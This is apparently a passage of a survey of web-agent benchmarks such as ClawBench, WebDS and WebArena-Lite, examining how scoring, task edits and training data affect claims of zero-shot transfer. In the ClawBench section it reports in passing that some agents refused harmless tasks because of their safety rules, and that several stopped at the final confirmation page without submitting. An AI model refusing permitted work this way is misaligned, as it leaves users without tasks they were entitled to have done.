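The loss of easy tasks, the ban on other websites, and the stricter human judging probably lowered the score, while help with CAPTCHAs and outages would have raised it. Nobody can say how many points each change accounts for, because Akkil and colleagues did not run Operator on the old tasks under the new rules, and could not establish which tasks OpenAI had removed or who had judged its runs. Emergence AI makes Agent-E, a competitor of Operator, which is a reason for some caution. But Xue and colleagues, at two universities, had also found that Operator scored well below 87% on a different set of tasks.

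The range of scores between websites matters as much as the average. With only 35 tasks per site, chance could move the Booking.com score by about 16 points either way, but even 16 points higher it would be far below 100%. An agent's average therefore depends heavily on which sites the benchmark includes. This supports testing on many websites, and it is a problem for WebVoyager, which has 15 sites, as well as for WebArena, which has a handful.

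### Two papers, two different tests

The strongest objection to live sites is that two teams using the same benchmark may not have run the same test. Akkil and colleagues compared how developers had run WebVoyager, and the table shows three of those runs alongside the original.

| Agent | Tasks | Changes to the tasks | Who judged | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | 643 | None | People | 59.1% |
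| Agent-E | 643 | Dates moved forward eight months | People | 73.2% |
| Skyvern 2.0 | 635 | 8 removed, others made easier | Automatic judge | 85.8% |
| Browser Use | 588 | 55 removed as impossible | Automatic judge, with people rechecking only failures and unclear cases | 89% |

Skyvern's developers changed a request for a five-star cookie recipe to one with at least 4.5 stars, which is much easier to find. Browser Use's developers removed 55 tasks, many of which Akkil and colleagues consider merely difficult. If all 55 counted as failures, Browser Use's score would be about 81%. Its judging also raised the score, because people could change a wrongly failed run to a success but never looked for runs the judge had wrongly passed.

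*WebSight* (2025), a paper on an agent that works from screenshots, reports a score of 68% on 50 WebVoyager tasks and lists it next to scores from the full set. With so few tasks, chance could move the result by about 13 points either way.

Researchers keep editing the tasks as the websites change. *UI-Venus-2 Technical Report* (2026) removed about 48 tasks that had become impossible and updated the dates in about 50 others. These edits keep the benchmark usable, but they also mean that scores from 2024 and 2026 come from different sets of tasks on different versions of the websites.

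Developers also differ in how they handle websites that block their agents. He and colleagues told their agent to respect CAPTCHAs and look for the information elsewhere. The developers of Agent-E counted a blocked task as a failure. *Surfer 2* (2025), a paper on an agent for browsers, desktops and phones, describes switching between internet addresses to avoid blocks and sending all the tasks that relied on Google to Bing. An agent's score therefore depends partly on how its developers deal with bot detection, which has little to do with how well the agent understands a web page.

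A visitor's location can also change what a live website shows. Akkil and colleagues note that ESPN's home page can show or hide sports such as ice hockey depending on the country, and that European visitors often have to deal with cookie notices first. Agent-E's developers ran their test from India, while most of the other developers didn't report a location.

Live scores are still useful for comparing two agents that the same team tests in the same week, from the same place and with the same judge, because both agents face nearly the same conditions. Comparisons between scores from different papers are unreliable.

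### ClawBench

In most WebVoyager and Online-Mind2Web tasks, the agent has to find something, because testers can't let it place real orders. Newer live benchmarks are more demanding. Odysseys, described in *UI-Venus-2 Technical Report*, has 200 long tasks that cross several websites and come from realistic browsing. *ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 144 live websites with 153 tasks that change something on the site, such as making a purchase, booking an appointment or applying for a job.

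Zhang and colleagues let the agent do almost the whole task on the real website, including its form checks, logins and bot detection. A person first completes the task and identifies the message from the browser to the website that would make it final, such as the one that places an order. When the agent sends a matching message, software in the browser records its contents and stops it before it reaches the site. In a trial on all 153 tasks, the software stopped every final message that a person sent and did not interfere with ordinary browsing.

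The method works only for tasks with a single irreversible step, so Zhang and colleagues left out tasks with more than one. They also excluded tasks that require a code sent by phone, a government ID check, or a real payment that they couldn't safely intercept.

An LLM judge based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 then compares the agent's run with the person's. It receives video, screenshots, network traffic, the agent's messages and browser actions, and the contents of the blocked message. The agent may take a different route from the person but must submit the correct details. The judge's verdicts matched those of human reviewers on 93.46% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's runs and 84.97% of GPT-5.4's. The judge didn't favour its own model, since the reviewers gave Sonnet a slightly higher score than the judge did.

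| Model | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33.3% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 26.1% |
| GLM-5 | 24.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 19.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 6.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 3.3% |

All eight models failed the same 68 tasks, and no task was solved by all eight. These are the paper's latest scores, but newer models have since come out.

GPT-5.4's result is the most surprising, because OpenAI had reported 92.8% for it on Online-Mind2Web. In ClawBench, it averaged only 13 tool calls per task and quit in 85 of 153 cases. GPT-5.4 may work badly in OpenClaw, the harness all eight models used. Some agents also refused harmless tasks because of their safety rules.

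Six of the eight models also often reached the final confirmation page but didn't press the button. Other agents got stuck at bot checks and kept trying. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made 120 tool calls in a typical failed run and 64 in a typical successful one, so giving it more steps would not fix most of its failures. A low ClawBench score can therefore mean that the agent couldn't use the site, that the site blocked it, or that it declined to finish. All three matter to someone who wants a job application sent, but only the first shows a lack of skill with unfamiliar pages.

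Zhang and colleagues accept that nobody can repeat their test exactly, so they keep the full recordings to let others at least check each verdict after a website has changed. Repeated runs are also expensive, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost $7.51 per task, or about $1,150 for the whole benchmark.

### WebDS, live and self-hosted

Hsu, Yam and colleagues (2025) tried to combine the two kinds of test in *WebDS*, a benchmark of 870 data-analysis tasks on 29 websites. The sites include US health and climate agencies' websites, a music database and a football statistics site. An agent might have to download figures on public transport staff, put them in a spreadsheet and draw a chart. One track uses the live sites, and the other uses Docker copies of some of them, frozen as they were when the benchmark was built. Hsu and colleagues keep 400 of the tasks private so that developers can't train on them.

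The best agent, Browser Use with GPT-5.1, completed 22.2% of the tasks on the live track. With the older GPT-4o, Browser Use completed 12.9%, although it had scored over 80% on WebVoyager. AgentOccam completed 4.8%, compared with 45.7% on WebArena. Six people with data science experience completed about 90%, with up to 30 minutes per task. They attempted only tasks with reference answers, so the gap between people and agents may be somewhat smaller on the full set.

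The low scores are weak evidence that live websites are hard to use. Hsu and colleagues sorted 764 failed runs by cause. In 40.2% of them, the agent reached the right information but misread or misused it, and in 28.8% it misunderstood the question. Only 6.5% failed because the agent went to the wrong place or didn't notice that a click or a filter had no effect. The tasks are difficult mainly because they require careful analysis, and they would probably be nearly as difficult on frozen copies of the sites.

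Running the same agent on the same WebDS tasks on both tracks could test that directly, but Hsu and colleagues report scores only for the live track. When they tested their human participants, the live sites were still identical to the copies, so an early comparison would have found little difference. A comparison now could show how much changes to the live sites have affected scores.

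## How WebArena-Lite is built, run and scored

WebArena-Lite is one of five parts of *VisualAgentBench*, which a team led by Tsinghua University presented at ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference. The other parts test agents in a simulated household, in the game Minecraft, on an Android phone and on faulty web-page styling. The team wanted to test models that read images as well as text, and to supply training data, which most agent benchmarks at the time lacked. They wrote new tasks for the other four parts, but for the web they adapted WebArena because they considered it suitable already.

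### From 812 tasks to 165

WebArena-Lite contains 165 of WebArena's 812 tasks, each from a different template, and leaves out tasks that involve more than one website. The team describes the tasks as representative but gives no rule for choosing one version of a template over another. The tasks cover five sites: the shop, its administration pages, the forum, GitLab and the map.

Choosing one task per template avoids near-duplicates, but testers can no longer check whether an agent passes every version of the same request. Leaving out tasks that span several sites probably makes the test easier, since every agent in WebArena-Pro did worse on tasks that involved several applications.

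The main gain from WebArena-Lite is speed. According to *VAB-WebArena-Lite*, the software's guide, a full WebArena run usually takes more than six hours and a WebArena-Lite run about 40 minutes. With a fifth of the tasks, WebArena-Lite should take a fifth of the time, or a little over 70 minutes. The rest of the saving probably comes from the recommended script, which splits the tasks into eight groups and runs them in parallel.

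The smaller test is also less precise. At a success rate of 30%, chance could move a score by about seven percentage points either way on 165 tasks, compared with about three on 812. The actual loss of precision is somewhat smaller, because tasks made from the same template give partly the same information.

### The repaired tasks

The team also corrected faulty tasks. Their paper gives the number as 30 in one passage and 39 in another, and it lists 38. Eleven of the listed tasks are for the map site, more than for any other site. The table shows some of the repairs.

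| Task | Original check | Repaired check |
|---|---|---|
| Submit a merge request and assign Roshan Jossy as reviewer | Reviewer is Justin Armstrong | Reviewer is Roshan Jossy |
| Name the customer with the fifth most completed orders | Jane Doe | Matt Baker |
| Give the driving time from Pittsburgh to Philadelphia | 5h 47m | 8h 33m |
| Give the zip code of Chatham University | Answer must be identical to the reference | Answer must contain the reference |
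| Summarize customer reviews of the Amazon Echo Dot | "N/A" | LLM judge compares the answer with a reference summary |

In the first task, an agent that did exactly what the user asked would have failed. The new driving time is presumably the one the copied map calculates, since the real drive takes about five hours. An agent that answered from general knowledge would therefore be marked wrong.

Half of the 38 repairs replaced a strict rule about wording with a looser one. Five of these tasks now accept any answer that contains the reference, and an LLM judge scores the other 14. WebArena Verified, by contrast, later removed the judge altogether. The repairs didn't fix every scoring error, since Gan and colleagues found correct runs among the rejected ones.

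### One task from start to finish

The *VisualAgentBench* paper illustrates the procedure with a task in which the agent has to change the user's status message, a feature of GitLab.

Before the test, the tester starts the websites and enters their addresses in the settings. One script then writes a configuration file for each task, and another logs in to every site and saves the cookies so the agent doesn't have to log in. The software is a modified copy of VisualWebArena's, and the guide specifies which version to install.

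The harness opens the starting page and takes a screenshot with numbered elements, as in VisualWebArena. The model receives the screenshot, a text list of the clickable elements and the user's instruction. At later steps, the harness keeps the text of earlier steps in the conversation but drops their screenshots, because long runs with many images were expensive and the models handled multiple images poorly.

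The model can choose from 12 actions. Nine are familiar ones, such as clicking, typing and scrolling. The other three open a tab, close a tab and go forward a page.

For the status task, the model first clicks the user's picture, which opens a menu. On the new screenshot, "Edit status" is element 21, so the model clicks 21 next. The agent then has to enter the new status and save it. The typing action presses Enter afterwards unless the model turns this off, so an agent can submit a form before finishing it.

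The agent can take up to 20 steps per task. If it stops in time, the evaluator reads the page for some tasks and compares the status with the expected one. For others, it checks the answer or the final URL, using WebArena's rules. A scoring script then calculates the success rate over all tasks.

According to the guide, testers should reset every website between rounds, and a reset takes three to five minutes. Within a round, changes to a site can still carry over from one task to the next, as in WebArena. Running eight groups at once adds to this problem, because tasks from different groups can reach a site in a different order each round.

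The guide describes a second, text-only way to run the benchmark. It uses the format of WebRL, a method for training web agents through trial and error, whose agent the guide lists among the best on WebArena-Lite. The model gets a written version of the page instead of a screenshot and has a different set of actions. Two teams can therefore follow the official instructions and still give their agents different versions of the same page.

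### The training data

The *VisualAgentBench* team released 1,186 training trajectories along with the 165 test tasks. They made them in four steps:

1. They listed the basic functions of each website and items on it, such as product categories and prices.
2. Five of the researchers wrote about 40 task prototypes, which are task wordings with blanks, and a program to solve each one.
3. They filled the blanks with both valid and invalid items, so that some requests had no solution, and had a language model reword the instructions for variety.
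4. They ran the programs on the websites and recorded every screenshot and action.

One sketch of such a program clicks on a product, chooses "price" from a menu and scrolls until a given item appears. The finished set contains 9,522 steps, with about eight steps per trajectory and about 30 trajectories per prototype.

The team had also considered collecting examples from human annotators or language-model agents. In early trials, annotators worked slowly because the copies can look very different from the sites they imitate. WebArena's map, for example, is OpenStreetMap, while most people are used to Google Maps. Language-model agents completed fewer than 20% of WebArena's tasks, so collecting successful runs from them would have been inefficient.

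Programs are inexpensive and accurate, but the team acknowledges that they rarely show trial and error. A program goes straight to the right page, so a model that copies it gets few examples of noticing a mistake and turning back.

These trajectories come from the same websites as the test, so a model trained on them faces new tasks on known sites, the easiest of the four kinds of "unseen". The prototypes also cover each site's basic functions, so some of them probably resemble test tasks. WebArena-Lite was therefore built for in-domain training and testing. It can test transfer only if the agent had no training on these sites.

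Some later researchers use a different training set, the 647 WebArena tasks outside WebArena-Lite. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) describes these as the training tasks, and *Agent Learning via Early Experience* drew its training runs from them. This set may be closer to the test than the scripted one, because most of its tasks are probably other versions of test tasks, with a different product, date or project name. WebArena has more than three tasks per template on average, and WebArena-Lite took only one from each template it used.

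A paper that mentions "the WebArena-Lite training set" could mean either collection, and the difference could affect its score.

### The first scores

The first WebArena-Lite results date from 2024, and all the models have since been replaced.

| Model | Extra training on the sites | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | No | 20.6% |
| GPT-4 Vision | No | 18.8% |
| GPT-4o | No | 18.2% |
| Claude 3 Opus | No | 7.9% |
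| Gemini 1.5 Pro | No | 7.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | No | 7.2% |
| InternVL-2 (open) | Yes | 7.9% |
| Qwen2-VL (open) | Yes | 6.7% |
| GLM-4V (open) | Yes | 5.5% |

GPT-4o mini passed 34 tasks and GPT-4o passed 30, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4o clearly outscored GPT-4o mini on average across all five parts of VisualAgentBench, 36.2% to 20.5%, so the web result does not reliably show which model was stronger overall.

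The commercial models had worked examples in their prompts, so their scores are not strictly zero-shot.

Before training, the open models rarely followed the instructions and scored 0% in preliminary trials. Training on the released trajectories raised the best of them to 7.9%, or 13 tasks, less than half of GPT-4o's score. The effect may have been small because the team trained each model on all five parts of VisualAgentBench at once, and only about a quarter of the 4,482 trajectories were web trajectories. Still, practice on the test websites did not guarantee a high score, and it mattered less than what the model could do beforehand.

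The team also read about 20 failed runs from each of GPT-4o and InternVL-2. Each model kept repeating the same actions in 40% of its runs. GPT-4o treated the task as finished when it wasn't in 30% of its runs, and InternVL-2 did so in 45%. Only 5% of GPT-4o's runs failed because they ran out of steps in some other way. The percentages are rough because the samples are small, but both models mostly failed by not detecting that something had gone wrong.

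GPT-4o was also slow to recover from mistakes. In successful runs where it made and corrected one, recovery took six steps on average, almost a third of the number allowed. Its success rate was 4.3% in runs that included a wrong action, compared with 18.2% overall. On the household tasks the drop was much smaller, from 41.4% to 32.5%. The team suggests that actions in graphical interfaces are often hard to reverse.

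### WebArena-Lite-v2

Liu, Xie and colleagues (2025) introduced a revised version, WebArena-Lite-v2, in *ScaleCUA*. They found that the original didn't suit agents that use computers through screenshots alone, and that some tasks were impossible. They removed 11 tasks that need several browser tabs, which left 154. They also added map data, revised instructions and checks, and replaced the rule that an answer must match the reference exactly. Some tasks still have fixed answers.

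Screenshots taken by a program controlling a browser leave out parts that the browser draws separately from the page, such as the options in some drop-down lists and pop-up dialogs. An agent that relies on screenshots would open such a list and not see the options. Liu and colleagues solved this by redrawing those elements inside the page.

The second version explains why some 2026 papers use 154 tasks instead of 165. One example is *Don't Retrain, Remix* (Ishmam, Pham-Dinh and Marino, 2026), which uses this version to test a method for adapting agents to new websites. Its percentages for individual sites fit only one set of small task counts: 44 for the shop, 35 for its administration pages, 30 for GitLab, 26 for the map and 19 for the forum, which add up to 154. The shop and its administration pages make up about half of the test, so an agent that is good with this one shop program has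 a large advantage.

Readers can sometimes work out from the score which version was used. Liu and colleagues report 47.4% for their largest model, ScaleCUA-32B, which matches 73 of 154 tasks but no whole number of tasks out of 165. This works only for single runs, because an average over several runs can take many more values.

Scores on the two versions are not comparable. GPT-4o scored 18.2% on the first version in 2024, but 2.0% on the second with a budget of 15 steps and 3.3% with 50. The removal of 11 tasks explains less than half of this drop. Even if all 11 had been among the 30 tasks that GPT-4o passed, the remaining 19 passes would have given it about 12%. Most of the drop probably comes from how the agent selects page elements. In VisualAgentBench it could name a numbered element, but in the second version it had to give the position of a click on a plain screenshot, which GPT-4o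 did badly.

Another result by Liu and colleagues supports this explanation. When GPT-4o only planned the actions and a small model trained to find elements on a screen located where to click, the pair scored 28.6% with 15 steps and 35.1% with 50. The *VisualAgentBench* team had also found that an open model struggled to locate elements without the numbers.

Ishmam and colleagues use the same 154 tasks but give their agents a text outline of the page, through Browser Use's harness. In this setup, the small model Qwen3.5-4B scored 21.9% without any training on the sites. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an older and much larger model, scored 15.6% when Liu and colleagues tested it with screenshots and 15 steps. These scores don't establish whether the newer model is better, because the two teams gave their models different views of the page.

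### What a paper has to state

A WebArena-Lite score is comparable with another only if both papers give the following details and the details match.

- The version of the tasks, either the original 165 or the 154 of the second version, and any further edits.
- What the agent sees and how it chooses an element. As GPT-4o's results show, this can matter more than the choice of model.
- The step budget. Raising it from 15 to 50 took ScaleCUA-32B from 44.2% to 47.4%, but Qwen2.5-VL-72B fell from 15.6% to 14.4%. The official budget is 20, while Gan and colleagues used 15 and 25.
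- Any help in the prompt, such as worked examples, a memory or directions. Gan and colleagues had written directions for 143 of the 165 tasks.
- All training on the five websites, with its source: the 1,186 scripted trajectories, the other 647 WebArena tasks, or something else. Without this, readers can't tell whether the score measures transfer at all.
- When the tester reset the sites, and whether tasks ran in parallel. Gan and colleagues reset the sites and renewed the logins before each evaluation.
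- Which model served as the LLM judge, and whether people corrected its verdicts or those of the fixed rules. A corrected score should appear next to the original one.
- The number of runs. Ishmam and colleagues average three. When Gan and colleagues added directions to GPT 5.5's prompt at 25 steps, the agent gained 20 tasks and lost 14, after human correction. The net gain of six tasks was too small to rule out chance, so a single run can't settle a difference of three or four points between two agents.

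## The case that WebArena-Lite measures zero-shot transfer

The evidence that WebArena-Lite measures zero-shot transfer is the gain in success rate after training, since the success rate alone partly reflects what the model could do before anyone trained it on web tasks. Suppose a team trains a model only on websites other than the five in WebArena-Lite, and the model then passes more of the 165 tasks than it did before. That training couldn't have taught the model where the benchmark's online shop keeps its sales reports, so the improvement must have come from what it learned on other websites.

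Comparing the model with its base version also partly addresses the concern that models already know the test sites' software from the public web. Both versions have that knowledge, so it raises both scores.

### The procedure and the gain

1. Test the base model on WebArena-Lite.
2. Collect trajectories from other websites, and remove any that come from the test sites.
3. Train the model on what is left.
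4. Test the trained model on the same tasks, with the same harness, prompt, step budget and evaluator, and with no worked examples from the test sites.
5. Subtract the first score from the second.

The gain is G = S(trained model) − S(base model), where S is the success rate on the same 165 tasks. Each additional task passed adds about 0.6 percentage points. G is a net figure, so a gain of eight tasks could mean eight new passes and no losses, or twenty new passes and twelve losses. If a team also improves the harness between the two tests, G no longer isolates the effect of training.

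### AgentTrek, a training set from live websites

Step 2 needs many recorded runs on other sites. *AgentTrek* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) made such a set from tutorials for on-screen tasks, found in RedPajama, a large public collection of web text. A language model rewrote the tutorials as tasks with numbered steps, and an agent running on GPT-4o followed the steps on the live website while software recorded each page and action.

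In a trial with 400 tasks, the agent succeeded on 52% when given the tutorial and about 16% when given only the goal. From 23,430 tutorials, Xu and colleagues got 10,398 successful runs on 127 websites. These runs averaged 12.1 steps and cost about $0.55 each.

GPT-4o also judged which runs had succeeded, and its verdicts matched human judgments 84% of the time. Its instructions told it to accept a run that did most things right but didn't save the change at the end, so some training examples may teach a model to stop too early.

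Xu and colleagues treat WebArena as a test on unfamiliar websites. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, scored 3.80% on the 812 tasks before training on AgentTrek and 10.46% afterwards. However, their example of what the recording agent sees is part of a page from a Magento admin panel, and two of WebArena's sites run on Magento. The page may be only an illustration, but a team that relies on AgentTrek for a zero-shot test should search the data for Magento pages first.

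### How Weasel chooses what to train on

*WEASEL* (Pesaran Zadeh, Choi and colleagues, 2026) starts from the idea that a model learns little from most recorded steps. An agent may scroll up and down, click the wrong link and go back before it does anything useful, and a model that copies all of these steps may learn habits specific to particular sites. The paper's method, Weasel, keeps three steps from each run.

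1. It shortens each page. The recording shows which element the agent acted on, so Weasel keeps that element and up to 60 on either side. Some AgentTrek pages run to 180,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). This works only for training data, because at test time nobody knows the right element in advance.
2. It gives each step t an importance score, Φ(t), which measures how closely the page matches the user's goal in meaning. The measure is BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare two texts.
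3. It gives each pair of steps a diversity score, D(i, j) = max(δ(sᵢ, sⱼ), δ(yᵢ, yⱼ)). Here s is the page, y is the agent's written reasoning together with its action, and δ is 1 minus the BERTScore of the two texts. Two steps count as different if either their pages or their answers differ.
4. It looks for the three steps with the highest total of importance scores plus diversity scores. It takes the best pair first, then adds the step that raises the total most.
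5. For Qwen3-8B, a model that reasons before it answers, it replaces the recorded reasoning. Qwen3-8B sees the goal, the page and the recorded action, and writes its own reason for taking that action. The action stays the same.

For example, if a run scrolls four times before opening a shop's returns policy, Weasel would tend to drop most of the scrolling steps because they look alike.

Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues tried every possible set of three steps for 1,877 runs and found that the shortcut in the fourth step had picked the best set in more than 96% of them.

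Weasel started with 52,000 AgentTrek steps, kept about 12,000, and trained on a random 10,000 of those. At three steps per run, the 12,000 steps would come from about 4,000 runs, so Weasel seems to have used less than half of AgentTrek.

### Weasel's results

The table gives success rates, in percent, for three small open models without extra training, after training on all 52,000 steps, and after training on Weasel's 10,000. The tests include WebArena, the toy pages of MiniWoB, and WorkArena, which runs on ServiceNow and has simpler tasks at level 1 and tasks that combine several steps at level 2. None of the models was trained on the benchmarks.

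| Model and training | WebArena-Lite | WebArena | MiniWoB | WorkArena level 1 | WorkArena level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, none | 16.4 | 18.0 | 61.1 | 35.2 | 1.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, all steps | 17.7 | 18.2 | 59.4 | 33.3 | 2.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, Weasel | 21.2 | 19.2 | 61.9 | 38.8 | 4.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, none | 5.5 | 5.2 | 41.8 | 4.8 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, all steps | 10.9 | 8.7 | 44.6 | 12.1 | 0.4 |
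| Qwen2.5-7B, Weasel | 14.5 | 9.5 | 48.0 | 12.4 | 4.7 |
| Gemma3-4B, none | 6.7 | 2.7 | 27.4 | 3.6 | 0.0 |
| Gemma3-4B, all steps | 9.1 | 4.3 | 28.6 | 3.3 | 0.0 |
| Gemma3-4B, Weasel | 11.5 | 5.5 | 30.6 | 4.5 | 3.0 |

Qwen3-8B passed 27 of the 165 WebArena-Lite tasks before training and 35 afterwards, so G = 21.2 − 16.4 = 4.8 points. The difference is only eight tasks, so chance could explain some of it. Training on all the steps took 88.5 hours instead of 8.3 and gained only about two tasks.

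The consistency of the results is stronger evidence than any single result. Weasel raised the scores of all three models on all five tests. It also worked with a second training set, which Murty, Zhu and colleagues (2024) built in *NNetNav* by letting an agent explore 15 live sites and having a language model write an instruction that each run would have fulfilled. Trained on the steps Weasel chose from this set, Qwen2.5-7B reached 12.1% on WebArena-Lite, though its MiniWoB score did not change. *NNetNav* had already reported a gain on the full WebArena, where Llama-3.1-8B rose from 1.0% to 9.5% after training only on the live sites.

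The project page, *Weasel* (2026), reports that Qwen3-8B scored 20.0% after training on WebArena itself, two tasks fewer than with Weasel. But Llama-3.1-8B did much better after training on WebArena's own sites (16.3%) than on live ones, so the Qwen result isn't a general rule.

Weasel's gains on WebArena-Lite are probably smaller than they look. One reason to think so is that the gains were smaller on the full WebArena, which uses the same websites. Qwen3-8B gained 1.2 points there, or about ten of the 812 tasks. It gained eight tasks on WebArena-Lite, whose 165 tasks are revised versions of tasks in the full set, so the other 647 may have contributed almost nothing. The repaired checks, a different LLM judge and the tasks that span several sites could account for part of the gap. But the other two models also gained less on the full set. Qwen2.5-7B gained 4.3 points instead of 9.0, and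 Gemma3-4B gained 2.8 instead of 4.8.

The second is that Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues compared versions of their method on WebArena-Lite. With Qwen2.5-7B, the standard settings scored 14.5%, and six variations scored between 10.3% and 12.8%. If they chose the standard settings because of these scores, the test tasks influenced the training, even though no test website appeared in it. The worst variation still beat the untrained model by 4.8 points, so choosing settings this way could explain some of Qwen2.5-7B's gain but not most of it.

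### VeriEnv's rebuilt websites

AgentTrek's runs come from live sites, where a language model has to guess whether each run succeeded. *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* describes VeriEnv, a system that rebuilds websites so that a program can check the result of each run.

A coding agent running on GPT-5.2 receives screenshots of a real site and writes a working imitation with its own database. It then browses the imitation, compares it with the screenshots, reports faults and repairs them. It also writes a set of commands for reading the site's data and a script that resets the site. Each site took 83.5 minutes and cost $3.60 on average.

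Next, a language model writes about 50 tasks per site, each with a program that computes the answer from the site's data. In one task, the agent must find the name and price of the cheapest apartment listed in Columbus, Ohio. The program sorts the listings by price and reads the first one, and the agent's answer must contain that name and price. If the program can't produce a clear result, VeriEnv drops the task.

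VeriEnv had a model attempt the tasks and kept only the runs that passed as training data, so the model learned mostly from its own successes.

Four graduate students checked a sample of 30 sites and tasks, with two students on each. The basic functions worked about 90% of the time. Navigation and forms always worked, while search worked 81% of the time and filters 88%. The students rated the sites' appearance 4.7 out of 5 and could carry out 90% of the tasks as written.

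The programmed checks did worse, with 76% judging completion correctly. Most of the errors arose because resetting a site could fill it with different random data, which made the stored answer wrong. Such an error would usually make the check reject a good run rather than accept a bad one, so it probably reduced the number of VeriEnv's training examples more than their quality. The developers could find these errors by running the programs again. With only 30 tasks, the true rate could be about 15 points above or below 76%.

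### VeriEnv's results by site

VeriEnv trained two small models on 97 rebuilt sites. It took its list of sites from Mind2Web and left out any that overlapped with the benchmarks' test sites. The trained models' percentages are consistent with a WebArena-Lite that has 46 tasks for the shop, 35 for the shop's administration pages, 21 for the forum, 32 for GitLab and 31 for the map.

| Site | Llama-3.2-3B, base | Llama-3.2-3B, VeriEnv | Qwen3-4B, base | Qwen3-4B, VeriEnv |
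|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop | 0.00% | 4.35% | 3.77% | 4.35% |
| Shop administration | 2.86% | 17.14% | 6.67% | 20.00% |
| Forum | 9.52% | 19.05% | 4.17% | 23.81% |
| GitLab | 3.13% | 15.63% | 13.89% | 12.50% |
| Map | 3.23% | 12.90% | 14.29% | 16.13% |
| All 165 tasks | 3.03% | 12.73% | 7.88% | 13.94% |

Llama-3.2-3B went from completing 5 tasks to 21, a gain of 9.70 percentage points (one passage of the paper gives 9.09). Qwen3-4B went from 13 to 23, a gain of 6.06 percentage points. The base Qwen3-4B's per-site rates don't fit the same task counts, since 3.77% is 2 of 53, not 2 of 46, so its totals are more reliable than its per-site rates.

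The models improved least on the shop, which has the most tasks, and each trained model passed only two of them. This would be surprising if the models had learned general shopping skills, because VeriEnv's rebuilt sites include retailers such as Best Buy and Target. The models improved far more on the administration pages, where the Llama model passed one task before training and six afterwards.

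The developers also tested on the 220 Online-Mind2Web tasks whose websites didn't block agents. The Llama model's score rose from 11.36% to 24.55%, and Qwen3-4B's from 13.18% to 20.45%. Qwen3-4B improved mainly on medium-difficulty tasks (9.41% to 23.53%), and its score on hard tasks fell slightly. The scores by difficulty seem to cover only 185 tasks, so the overall scores are again more reliable.

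Online-Mind2Web is weaker evidence of zero-shot transfer than WebArena-Lite here. The developers began with 136 candidate websites, which also happens to be the number of sites in Online-Mind2Web. Of these, 39 failed to build or yielded no usable tasks, leaving 97. Any sites that overlapped with Online-Mind2Web must therefore have been removed before the count of 136, and the paper doesn't list them. WebArena-Lite avoids this problem because its shop and forum are not copies of any site on the Mind2Web list.

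A second VeriEnv experiment trained agents on rebuilt versions of WebArena's own sites. Its results show that training on a rebuilt site can help agents on the original, but these gains are not zero-shot transfer.

### Website skills or the action format

The gain formula doesn't separate two things a model learns from training on other websites: how to use websites and how to write its actions. In BrowserGym, which was used for both AgentTrek's recordings and Weasel's tests, an agent must write click('a51') to click element a51. A model that picks the correct link to the sales reports will still fail if it writes "click on Reports".

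Learning the format raises the score on every website the harness can open, so in a sense it transfers. The gain can be large, as the 0% scores of the untrained open models in *VisualAgentBench* suggest. But learning the format doesn't help an agent find a setting on an unfamiliar page, and it may be useless in another harness.

For Qwen3-8B, learning the action format explains little of the gain. The model completed 61.1% of the MiniWoB tasks before any training, so it must already have been writing valid actions most of the time. As a direct control, Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues also trained it on 10,000 steps picked at random from AgentTrek, in the same format as the steps Weasel picked. The table shows WebArena-Lite scores after training on each kind of step, with and without the rewritten reasoning. The base model scored 16.4%.

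| Reasoning in the training data | Random steps | Steps chosen by Weasel |
|---|---|---|
| As recorded | 16.5% | 17.0% |
| Rewritten by Qwen3-8B | 18.2% | 21.2% |

Random steps with the recorded reasoning gained nothing, so seeing the format 10,000 times was not enough. With rewritten reasoning, random steps gained three tasks and Weasel's steps gained eight. At least five of the eight therefore depend on which steps the model saw. (The project page gives both random scores as one task lower.)

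The table also shows that rewriting the reasoning, without changing the pages or the actions, added seven tasks to Weasel's score. This is hard to explain if the gain comes from website skills. Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues argue that reasoning in another model's style disrupts training, and that rewriting it lets the model benefit from the chosen steps. That is plausible, because Qwen3-8B's score on WorkArena level 1 fell from 35.2% to 15.5% after training on all the shortened pages with the recorded reasoning.

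Format could explain more of the gain for the two weaker models. Qwen2.5-7B passed 9 tasks before training, 15 after training on random steps and 24 with Weasel, so up to six of the 15 tasks it gained with Weasel could come from the format. Elsewhere the paper gives 18 tasks for what appears to be the same random recipe, which would raise that limit to nine. Gemma3-4B passed 11, 14 and 19 tasks under the same three conditions, so up to three of the eight tasks it gained could come from the format.

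Random steps are an imperfect control, however, because Weasel favors steps with different answers, and an answer includes the action. Its selection may therefore contain more kinds of action than a random one and teach the format more completely. One of the paper's comparisons makes this plausible. Qwen2.5-7B scored 9.7% when Weasel counted only differences between pages and 13.9% when it counted only differences between answers, close to the full method's 14.5%. Variety in answers mattered more than variety in pages, which is not what one would expect if the model were mainly learning to cope with new layouts. But varied answers could also teach better decisions, and the scores can't separate the two explanations.

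VeriEnv's comparisons do not rule out the format explanation. VeriEnv compares its training runs with two other training sets, Synatra, which turns written tutorials into runs, and ADP, which merges many existing sets into one. On WebArena-Lite, the Llama model improved with both, but less than with VeriEnv. Qwen3-4B fell from 7.88% to 3.64% with Synatra and to 6.06% with ADP, and VeriEnv reports that ADP's mixture made it harder for the model to keep to the expected action format. VeriEnv's runs come from successful attempts in a consistent format, so they would raise scores more than the other two sets even if they taught nothing about websites. VeriEnv also cites the "structured thought and action tokens" in its runs as a reason for the improvement.

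The paper's best evidence that training taught website skills is that scores generally rose as more rebuilt sites were added to the training. But more sites also meant more runs, which gave more practice with the format. Training on the same number of runs from 10 sites and from 97 would separate website skills from format practice, as would counting how many actions the harness rejected before and after training.

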